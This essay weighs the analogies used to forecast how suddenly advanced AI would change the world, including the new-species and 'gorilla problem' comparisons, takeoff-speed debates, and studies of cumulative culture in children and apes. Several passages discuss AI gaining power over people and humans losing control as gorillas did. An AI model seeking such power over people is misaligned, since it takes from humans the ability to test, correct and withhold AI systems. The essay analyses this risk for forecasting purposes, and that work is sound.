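# Will advanced AI change the world suddenly, comprehensively and disruptively? What comparisons with species and human culture can show

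## The three questions, and when a comparison counts as evidence

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means, roughly, computer systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Forecasters disagree about how fast such systems would change the world, how much of life they would change, and how disruptive the change would be. Nobody has seen a change of exactly this kind, so forecasters use comparisons. Some compare AI to a new species, some to writing or science, and some to the steam engine or electricity. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that technical knowledge settles rather little of the dispute. They say the camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what time span predictions make sense, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run. They probably understate the role of technical evidence somewhat,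 since researchers can measure how much of their own work AI does. But their argument helps explain why well-informed people can look at the same systems and make such different forecasts for the coming decades.

Two essays from April 2025 came to represent the two sides. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario, with dates, in which a fictional company uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and expected gradual effects. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they object to visions of AI as "akin to a separate species". Later that year, writers from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*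 in Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best humans. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it within ten years.

### Sudden, comprehensive, disruptive

A change is sudden if it happens quickly compared with earlier progress and with the time people and institutions need to respond. It is comprehensive if it reaches most kinds of work and most areas of life. It is disruptive if it displaces existing jobs, institutions or holders of power faster than they can adapt.

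A change can be sudden without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, and a steep curve need not contain one. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example. Suppose the computing needed to train a certain class of AI model has halved every year, and automation then makes research a hundred times faster. The computing needed now halves every 3.65 days. If ordinary research would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten more years, the faster research hits them after 18 to 37 days. Yearly measurements would show a jump, even though daily ones would show a smooth curve.

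Chess shows that a change can be sudden without being comprehensive or disruptive. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and by 2006 a program on an ordinary computer had beaten a later champion. Human play had taken centuries to reach that level. Programmers had worked on chess since about 1950, so only the passage through the top human level was sudden. The change stayed inside chess, and grandmasters still play each other for money. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think rather few real-world tasks resemble chess, because human limits rarely show so badly elsewhere.

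By contrast, farming took several thousand years to spread from the Near East to the Atlantic coast of Europe, but it eventually changed diet, settlement, property, disease and population size. A band of foragers whose hunting grounds filled up with farmers over a few generations had no good way to adapt and remain foragers. A slow change can still be disruptive if the people it affects adapt more slowly or cannot adapt at all.

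Electricity spread slowly too. Edison's first central station in New York opened in 1882, and electric motors took nearly four decades to supply most of the power in American factories. Electricity reached almost everything and put some trades out of business, but firms, workers and governments largely adapted to it.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) lists seven great upheavals, from writing to the internet, and concludes that none was a true break, since institutions eventually absorbed each of them. One is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492, which in his account states and markets absorbed. That is true of European states and markets, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive it. Whether a change counts as disruptive therefore depends on whose institutions we consider, and a history of the institutions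 that survived will tend to undercount disruption.

Makrehchi also proposes a test for AI. If labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, the old pattern of technological change holds, but a break from it becomes more likely if the change overwhelms them within months. The test is useful because someone could run it, but it ties disruption to speed, and the foragers show that one can occur without the other.

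### Four terms behind the comparisons

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that people pass on by learning and improve over generations, until it exceeds what any one person could have invented. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, notes in the blog post *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) that what an animal such as a cat learns over its life is lost when it dies, whereas human skills build up through language and writing. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy can use, but only after many complementary changes in equipment, skills and organisation do its benefits appear. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples.

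An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that years of progress fit into months or less. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, which is how often something happened in those cases. The difficulty is deciding which past cases are similar enough to the one being forecast. *The Outside View's Domain*, a short philosophical dialogue, uses the example of sleep. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that the next person will probably sleep eight hours, but should be less confident in a prediction about a cat. The choice of class can also largely determine the conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, arguing that they move from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the claim that AI is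 normal.

### What makes an analogy evidence

An argument by analogy takes a known case and a new one, lists respects in which they agree, picks out a further feature of the known case, and concludes that the new case has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 for life on other planets as a specimen of a weak one. For Mars it looks like this:

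| Earth (known case) | Mars (new case) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| supports life | may support life |

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in such a table. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the two cases. Vertical relations run down each column and connect the features of one case, above all as cause and effect. Reid's table has many horizontal relations but no vertical relation to explain why a planet with a moon and a day should have animals on it.

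Collecting more likenesses doesn't make up for this if they have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives the example of "has the same colour as", said of swans, which has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with flocking. A likeness can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and present-day Mars resembles those lakes more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, so present-day Mars is a worse place to look for it than early Mars.

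Hesse therefore set three conditions for an acceptable analogy. The two cases must have observable likenesses. The vertical relations in the known case must be causal, with no strong reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the new one. Finally, no essential feature of the known case can be known to be missing from the new one. An analogy with flowing fluid guided the early theory of heat until physicists found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved, so the analogy no longer met Hesse's conditions.

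Her conditions are a little too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without appealing to causes. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning, though he had no causal theory linking the list to the prediction. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore loosened the conditions in 2010. He requires a clear connection, within the known case, between the shared features and the feature one wants to carry over. The connection may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. He also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. To judge whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given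 surface area, one writes out the proof for rectangles, notes which assumptions it uses, and checks whether any of them fails in three dimensions, rather than counting resemblances between rectangles and boxes.

This requirement is quite demanding for forecasts of technology. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended the law to thought. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had a trend for coal but only hoped that thought would follow it. The coal trend could have been evidence about thought only if whatever drove coal output up also drove ideas.

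Even a good analogy may show only that a hypothesis deserves serious investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from showing that the hypothesis has a certain probability, though people often confuse the two. Darwin claimed that the likeness between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals gave his theory only a "very slight degree" of probability, and he went on to look for other evidence. Similarly, a comparison between AI and some past event might justify preparing for an outcome without supporting a specific probability, such as 10 or 60 percent. John Norton, another philosopher of science, holds that each analogy depends on particular facts about the cases compared, and Bartha (2020) agrees with him that there is no universal schema for assessing analogies.

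### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how to choose

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog, argued over this problem in 2008, with self-improving AI as the test case. Yudkowsky distrusted comparison with past events altogether. His example in *The First World Takeover* was the origin of life. Before the first molecule that copied itself, nothing in the universe resembled what followed, and no extrapolation from earlier trends would have predicted animals. Predicting them would have required reasoning from the parts, by asking what happens once something copies itself.

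Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, answered that all reasoning uses some details and leaves out others, and that no choice of details is deep or shallow in itself. Working out how hard a hammer hits requires its length, the mass of its head and how it recoils, while judging it as a wall decoration requires its texture and colour. Comparing a hammer with a mask because their colours match is sensible when choosing what to hang in the hall, but silly when asking how much effort each takes to carry. Hanson proposed analysing the creation of machine minds with the concepts economists use to study innovation and growth. He claimed that, in those terms, it was relevantly similar to the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

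Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied the next day that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading comes close to assuming the conclusion. He distinguished grouping things by noticing similarities from grouping them by reasoning about causes. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or, without having seen a case, from his biochemistry and the poison's action on his nerves and muscles. He also pointed out that the hammer examples are direct assessments of the hammer, not new conclusions drawn from its membership in a group. Hanson answered in the comments that thousands of researchers had tested his concepts over decades, and that Yudkowsky's own scenario, a sudden speed-up through a stronger feedback loop, was the sort of process those concepts describe.

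An earlier exchange that June showed how the choice affects a forecast. Yudkowsky objected to predicting that the economy would double every month after the next great innovation, whether that was a self-improving superintelligence or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. For the drugs, he could believe a doubling time of about seven years. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He had never claimed that every innovation would have the same effect, only what to expect before knowing which one was next. That is a fair defence of a base rate, but it also means accepting that the estimate should change once the cause is known.

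But Hanson also had a strong point, which was that Yudkowsky's causal story was new and untested. In that story, natural selection and then human brains improved designs without much improving the process of design itself. Yudkowsky called this part of his argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. A reader commenting under *Whence Your Abstractions?* asked how much we think we know about the underlying mechanics, which is probably the right question. We know a great deal about how hemlock works, but in 2008 people knew very little about self-improving AI, and a causal model built on so little knowledge may be no more reliable than a crude base rate. Yudkowsky seems right that a grouping needs a causal reason behind it, but that doesn't show that his own causal reason was correct.

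### Three tests

Three tests come out of all this, and they apply to every comparison between AI and something else.

Does the same cause operate in both cases? Factories were slow to benefit from electricity, largely because owners had to rebuild them around it. If people also have to reorganise their work to benefit from AI, its effects will be slow too. The joint essay in Asterisk shows that both sides more or less accept this for current AI, with firms handing over tasks as they come to trust the systems and build the workflows. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at shifting to new tasks, which would remove much of the cause of the delay. So the comparison may hold up to a certain level of capability and fail above it. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that nobody will build strong AGI solely in a laboratory, because it needs experience of the real world, and gathering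 that experience limits the pace of development.

How many independent cases are there? The rise of humans over other apes is one. Hanson has three, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, but farming needed humans and industry needed farmers, so they are not fully independent. Makrehchi lists seven, but these include both writing and the printing press, which depended on writing. According to textbook guidelines, a conclusion is stronger when several analogies support it, and this is true to the extent that each analogy could have failed without the others. The number of cases matters less when the mechanism is well known, and one such case can be better evidence than seven whose mechanism is unknown. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that they were mountaintops. Earth was his only other example, but light and shadow work the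 same way in both places.

Which of the three properties does the comparison bear on? Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but they expect that it could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work. They are therefore closer to Kokotajlo and colleagues on how comprehensive the change will be than the titles of the two essays suggest, and the electricity comparison bears on how fast it will happen. The species comparison bears mainly on disruption, since people fear losing control to AI as other apes lost it to humans. Humans took many thousands of years to gain that control, so this history does not directly support a forecast that AI will gain it in ten years.

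## The comparison with a new species

People who compare AI to a new species usually have humans in mind. The human line split from the chimpanzee line some five to seven million years ago. Humans now control most of the planet, and chimpanzees survive where humans let them. The argument that AI could do the same to humans goes as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.
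2. The biological difference between humans and other apes is small, and it arose quickly in evolutionary time.
3. AI could open a similar gap over humans.
4. So a modest technical step could bring a sudden and comprehensive change.

Some versions of the comparison don't need all four premises. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his the "gorilla problem", which the Taipei Times (2024) summarizes. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans developed much larger brains and gorillas were marginalized. Russell worries that humans could lose control to machines in the same way. His argument needs only the first and third premises, and it would be just as worrying if the gap took a century to open. Suddenness comes from the second premise, which Yudkowsky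 has worked out in more detail than anyone else.

### Returns to brain size

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) rejects the inference that quadrupling an AI's computing power would produce a gain like that from apes to humans. He thinks most of the difference between the species lies in their brains' algorithms, or how the brains work. Organs can change size quickly under selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of humans, had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have needed much less than five million years.

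He does infer that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable to our ancestors. The human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about as much reproductive success in the brain as in the immune system, since otherwise selection would favour individuals who used it differently. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 percent, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink, much as a household with enough light will buy efficient bulbs and spend less on lighting. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Economists call the equivalent effect in lighting the Jevons paradox.

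This is a good argument for a fairly weak conclusion. It suggests that returns did not collapse as humans evolved, but it doesn't show how large they were. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit. Difficult births may have kept heads small, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Some people have brains 25 percent larger than average without being superintelligent. His main lesson is that human intelligence evolved without a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against models in which every fixed gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

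Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about time. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, a later human relative, and about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. If progress had been getting much harder, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. Nobody has measured how much intelligence improved in either interval, but Yudkowsky answers this objection with population genetics. Suppose a mutation raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s*. Its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2*s*, and in a population of *N* it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. For an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000, this gives a 6 percent chance and about 875 generations. A smaller advantage makes the spread both less likely and slower, so if improvements to the brain had stopped increasing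 reproductive success, brain evolution would have more or less stopped too.

But the formula uses the number of offspring, which is an imperfect measure of thinking. If people compete for the cleverest mates, those who are only slightly cleverer can have many more children. Yudkowsky concedes this and says we should lower our estimate of the returns to the extent that it happened.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander converts the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans into AI time. Animals have been evolving for about 500 million years since the Cambrian explosion, and AI research dates from the mid-1950s, so seven million years of evolution corresponds to about one year of AI research. He calls the comparison forced, and it is, since nothing links the two timescales. His comparison of neuron counts is more interesting.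 The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little outside the forest, while the second led to nuclear weapons and spaceships. An increase that looks routine beforehand might therefore have much larger effects than the one before it, which is why people worry about each new round of scaling up AI models.

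### Intelligence or power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the first premise. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They think the relevant property is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that we should ask how technology has changed human power.

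The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers the point about measurement with a 2017 parody paper that claims to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether one measures length, weight or volume, so size is not well defined either. Yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. In the same way, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make poor predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

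That answers the complaint about measurement well, but it doesn't answer the point about power. Mozart might not have outlived the tree shrew if he had been alone in a forest with no tools and no upbringing. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years with far less power over their surroundings than people have now, and cumulative culture accounts for much of the difference. So intelligence was probably necessary but not sufficient for human dominance. The AI Futures Project doubts that the dispute matters much, because Narayanan and Kapoor eventually agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing, whatever the capability is called.

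The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), has a different complaint about the scale. People who use one tend to put rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, a "village idiot" at 90 and Einstein at 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. On this picture the range of human ability is narrow, and a machine would cross it almost at once. Vinding checks the picture against chess, where the Elo system rates players by their results:

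| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Early beginner | about 300 |
| Novice | about 800 |
| Expert | 2000–2199 |
| Magnus Carlsen, the highest human rating | 2882 |
| Best possible machine (estimate) | about 3600 |

The range of human ability is wide, at least in chess. The best human is about 2,500 rating points above a beginner, while perfect play is only about 700 points above the best human. Computers took more than four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to get from novice level to Deep Blue's victory.

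Vinding admits that chess is only one example. Chess also has a ceiling, since nobody can do better than play without mistakes, and we don't know where the ceiling is for designing weapons or running a company. His figures are also less reassuring than they seem, because a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores about 1.5 percent against them. A gap that looks small on the rating scale can therefore decide nearly every game.

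### A step taken once

Vinding objects mainly to the third premise. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that improves from one generation to the next, while humans have both. He calls these zero-to-one differences and argues that they cannot be repeated. Biology, for example, went from having no theory of evolution to having one, and no later refinement can match that step. AI might know much more than we do, but the difference could not be as great as that between us and creatures with no concepts at all.

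He quotes Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, so they could understand a good deal about minds much more capable than their own. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who takes the extreme case of a computer built around an entire star. We can already use physics to work out how much computing it could do, and the speed of light to work out how long it would take to exchange messages with another such computer.

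Yudkowsky had considered this kind of objection, and replies to it, seven years earlier. Humans reached the moon partly because there are many of them and they can talk to each other. Learning to accumulate knowledge may have been a threshold that can be crossed only once. But humans may have only just crossed it. Speech is slow, whereas AI systems could transfer whole skills and run thousands of copies of an Einstein. On the other hand, the first 1 percent of sharing might be worth more than the other 99. A thousand creatures that share a little could outdo a hundred million that share nothing, even if a thousand perfect sharers could not outdo a hundred million that share a little. Yet the printing press only improved sharing, and its effects seem to have been enormous.

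He finds it even harder to believe that humans have reached the limit of abstract thought. Some people probably cannot learn linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly settle claims about one-time gains. He readily accepts that our ancestors crossed some thresholds, but does not believe that every large one is behind us. That seems right, though it is a claim about possible minds, and the history of apes does little to support it. We can't infer from one past threshold where the next one is, or whether AI is close to it. Vinding argues persuasively that advanced AI would not baffle people as politics baffles chimpanzees, but people could still lose to it. A chess grandmaster knows the rules and can understand many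 of a modern program's moves afterwards, but still loses to it.

### What natural selection rewarded

Even if AI could become much more intelligent than humans, we can conclude that it would do so suddenly only if we assume that the rise of humans shows how intelligence normally grows. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives what is probably the best reason to doubt this assumption.

His argument starts with what selection favoured in chimpanzees. A chimpanzee has to find food, avoid predators and get along with other chimpanzees. Skill at making technology, doing science or accumulating culture helps little with any of this, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could go unmade for millions of years. Natural selection also has no foresight, and it acts mainly on individuals. Passing on knowledge greatly benefits a group over many generations, but the teacher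 gains little. When circumstances changed and these skills became advantageous, many easy improvements were still available, so skills that selection had previously done little to improve then advanced very fast.

Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices and sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. Most of the work behind this apparent leap had already been done.

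AI developers are in a different position, according to Christiano, because they select for usefulness throughout. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, somebody will probably make it early. We should therefore expect useful but weaker systems to come before very powerful ones, and to have changed the world a great deal by the time the powerful ones arrive. The first of these predictions has held up fairly well. The AI Futures Project, which expects rapid change, cites a survey in which 62 percent of programmers already used AI to help them code, when no system could do everything a programmer does.

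Even so, Christiano does not expect change to be slow in the usual sense. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expects world output to double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling currently takes about 25 years. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

Yudkowsky answers, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that chimpanzees are nearly useless for building a nuclear plant because they are not general enough. The job takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, none of which any animal evolved to do. Human brains evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, but turned out to be able to do all of it. He concludes that some small changes to a brain open up many fields at once, and that AI researchers might come across one. He grants that the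 curve should look somewhat different if people are deliberately aiming for generality. Alexander, who was sympathetic to both men, thought the chimpanzee comparison should not carry much weight. Quintin Pope gives it no weight in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

### Ngo's objection

More than two years after Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that an influential argument had received very little scrutiny. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he split the argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. He roughly guessed that the first claim had a 50 percent probability and the second 30 percent.

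Ngo's doubts about the first claim come from asking why no other animal has advanced culture. He considers three explanations. First, selection may have failed to produce it even though it would have been useful, as Christiano thinks. It is hard for a single mutant to benefit from language, which needs listeners who have some reason to trust what they hear. But other kinds of cooperation have overcome such barriers by starting among relatives. Second, culture may be of little use until an animal is already good at other things. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong, which is 10 learners at 90 percent accuracy and 20 at 95 percent, so a small improvement in copying doubles the life of the skill. If that explains the rise of humans, the jump was a feature of intelligence, and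 AI developers could run into it too. Third, advanced cultural skills may be too complex for animals with lesser minds to acquire. Ngo put 45 percent on the first explanation, 40 percent on the second and 15 percent on the third.

On the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers have overlooked things before. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Today's developers also leave most of the design to an automatic training process, and they understand the result poorly. They may end up training systems on whatever is easy to measure and hoping that useful abilities follow. They would then not really be selecting for usefulness, and could miss something important, much as natural selection did. This seems to be his best point. But companies sell AI to customers, who do select for usefulness even when the training process doesn't.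 Ngo also notes, in Christiano's favor, that people can fill in for whatever an AI system does badly, so a lopsided system can still be valuable, while a lopsided animal tends to die.

Ngo's readers argued over what his numbers implied. One thought that Christiano's argument needed both claims to be true, which would give it only a 15 percent chance of being right (0.5 × 0.3, if the claims are independent). In that case, the reader thought, Ngo should have moved much further towards Yudkowsky than he had. Ngo replied that several levels down in an argument like this, he was no longer confident that they were arguing about the right thing.

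Another reader made a more basic objection. He agreed that simple changes to a chimpanzee-like animal were possible, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved, but he thought the important question was what selection rewarded, which doesn't depend on how clever the selector is. He gave the analogy of a physicist who has never studied abstract algebra and then learns it very quickly because a research problem requires it. The physicist's ability in algebra jumps suddenly, but he had been improving at physics all along, and we can infer little from the jump about how he will improve at physics in future. Ngo responded by asking whether monkeys would improve more smoothly than our ancestors did if we bred them for thousands of generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilization. The reader thought they would, and Ngo leaned slightly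 the other way.

Nobody can run that experiment, but the reader's argument seems stronger than Ngo's. Even a clumsy selector will tend to pick out useful systems if it is selecting for usefulness. Ngo's case now rests on the possibility that some abilities are worth little until several others are in place, and then become worth a great deal. That would be a fact about abilities, so researchers could look for it directly in AI systems instead of inferring it from apes.

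### Most new species change little

Another problem is that the comparison relies on a very unusual species. Almost every new species finds a place among the existing ones and leaves the rest of the world much as it was. Yudkowsky himself mentions that millions of species are poisonous and that none has taken over the whole "poison niche". If the reference class is new species, the base rate of taking over the planet is close to zero.

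At every point in the last 500 million years, some animal was the most intelligent alive. That position must have passed from one lineage to another many times, but only humans took over. Anyone who compares AI with a new most intelligent species, a much smaller class than new species in general, therefore needs to explain why being the most intelligent was enough for humans but not for the others, and why the same explanation would apply to AI.

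AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* faces a similar problem with technology. The research group finds that large discontinuities are rare, then asks whether there is any special reason to expect one near AGI, or human-level AI. One reason it considers is the success of humans over their close relatives. The group notes that this success suggests a jump in the returns to intelligence, but not necessarily in intelligence itself.

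Other sudden changes in nature aren't much help as comparisons. Ngo considers invasive species, which can spread very quickly, but he thinks the change is usually in their environment rather than in the species themselves. The rabbits that overran Australia, for example, were no fitter than the ones that stayed in England.

The low base rate may be misleading, because only a species like ours would be around to calculate it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes much longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if some locks are much harder than others. Likewise, if intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, observers should find those steps spread fairly evenly through their planet's history. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to humans are too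 short to be one of these steps. So human-like species may be rare because of something much earlier, and the last stage may have been fairly easy. The argument is ingenious, but Yudkowsky doesn't think we can learn anything very detailed about AI from this kind of reasoning.

He also gives a reason why humans were the exception, and we can check whether it applies to AI. Helpful mutations in the human line never reached chimpanzees, so the lead kept growing. Countries rarely pull away from each other like this, because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent, partly because China could import knowledge that others had produced. AI looks more like the countries than the apes, because companies learn from each other's systems and people can use much of what the systems produce. For one AI to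 leave everyone else behind as humans left chimpanzees behind, its improvements would have to not spread, for instance because its developers kept their methods secret or because other systems could not use the improvements.

### After the gap has opened

The comparison is therefore little help in predicting how fast a gap would open, but it is more useful for thinking about power. Gorillas would be no better off today if the human line had taken fifty million years to pull ahead instead of ten. Once the gap was large, their future depended on what humans wanted, and some gorillas are alive because some humans want them to be. If AI systems ever had a similar lead over people and could act on it, people would probably be in a similar position, which makes the possibility worth taking seriously.

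Unlike the gorillas' ancestors, humans have the advantage of building their possible successors on purpose. They can test AI systems, change them and decide not to release them. All of this is easier while the gap between humans and AI is small, so it matters a great deal how quickly that gap opens. To estimate that, we need evidence from somewhere other than apes.

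## Why human culture is not just another species

Polar bears can live on Arctic ice because, over thousands of generations, bears with thicker fur and more fat left more cubs. People's bodies had changed little when they reached the Arctic, but they had sewn clothes and harpoons. A child born there could learn to make these in about fifteen years, partly from adults who weren't relatives. Comparing humans to any other new species leaves out that they got ahead of related species in a new way.

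Humans pass information to their successors through two important inheritance channels, genes and culture. Anthropologists call this dual inheritance. Genetic mutations are random, and a useful one spreads only as fast as its carriers have children. But people can improve a tool on purpose and teach the improved version to anyone, including people their own age. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compares the spread of a skill through a population to an epidemic.

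If cultural learning, the second channel, made humans powerful, we should compare advanced AI to the arrival of a new process of change. The low base rate for new species would then be the wrong one to use. For this argument to hold, cultural learning must account for much of the difference between people and apes and change things faster than genes do. It must also explain human technology better than individual cleverness does, which is the hardest part to show.

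### Children and apes

If human brains were better at everything, small children should outperform apes on every kind of test, or on none until they grow up. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causality. The social tests covered communication, learning from others and understanding what others see or intend.

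Children and chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and orangutans got 59 percent. On the social trials, children got about 74 percent right, while the apes got 33 to 36 percent. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, Herrmann told reporters that these results contradict the "general intelligence hypothesis", the idea that humans differ from apes because bigger brains give them greater cognitive skills of every kind.

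The result is striking, but the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Human adults are better than apes at arithmetic and engineering. The experiment therefore shows which human abilities appear first, but not how much the later ones depend on culture. Humans also ran the tests for all three species, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

Brain evolution is still part of the explanation, since the social skills of the children in the experiment presumably have a genetic basis. The experiment suggests that evolution equipped the human brain to learn from other people. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that culture and language came from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear difference in its architecture. If so, a small biological change could have had a very large effect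 by opening the second channel.

Learning from others differs from building on what they found. In *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (2012), Lewis Dean and colleagues tested for the second ability by giving a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Sliding a door gave a modest reward, pressing a button as well gave a better one, and turning a dial after that gave the best.

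Although each group of chimpanzees had the box for about 30 hours, only one of the 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage, and no capuchin did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the longer solutions spread within the groups of children but not among the other primates. The children taught, imitated and shared a great deal, but because these behaviours occurred together, it's hard to tell which of them mattered most.

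Chimpanzees also seem reluctant to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way of getting a token out of a box, then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those who watched a skilled chimpanzee did switch. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) studied the same kind of choice in 167 American children aged three to five, and most who had learned the inefficient method changed to the better one. So chimpanzees can adopt improvements, but they need a stronger reason than children do, and a population that ignores improvements while the old way still works won't accumulate many.

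### How fast culture changes

It isn't obvious that culture changes faster than genes. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change shape measurably from one year to the next. Perreault therefore compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the width of arrowheads and the thickness of cooking pots, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. He measured both in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) per million years:

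rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years.

Simple averages of these rates would mislead, because both animals and artefacts seem to change faster over short intervals. Over long ones, changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Perreault fitted a line relating rate to interval for each group and then compared the two groups at equal intervals:

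| Interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about 1% | about 1% |
| 1 year | about 1.5% | about 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | about 6% | about 42% |

Over a thousand years, the artefacts changed nearly six times as fast as the animals. Culture also changes faster per generation, if a human generation is taken as 20 years. This speed lets humans, who breed slowly and have a long childhood, adapt at a pace that otherwise only short-lived animals can manage.

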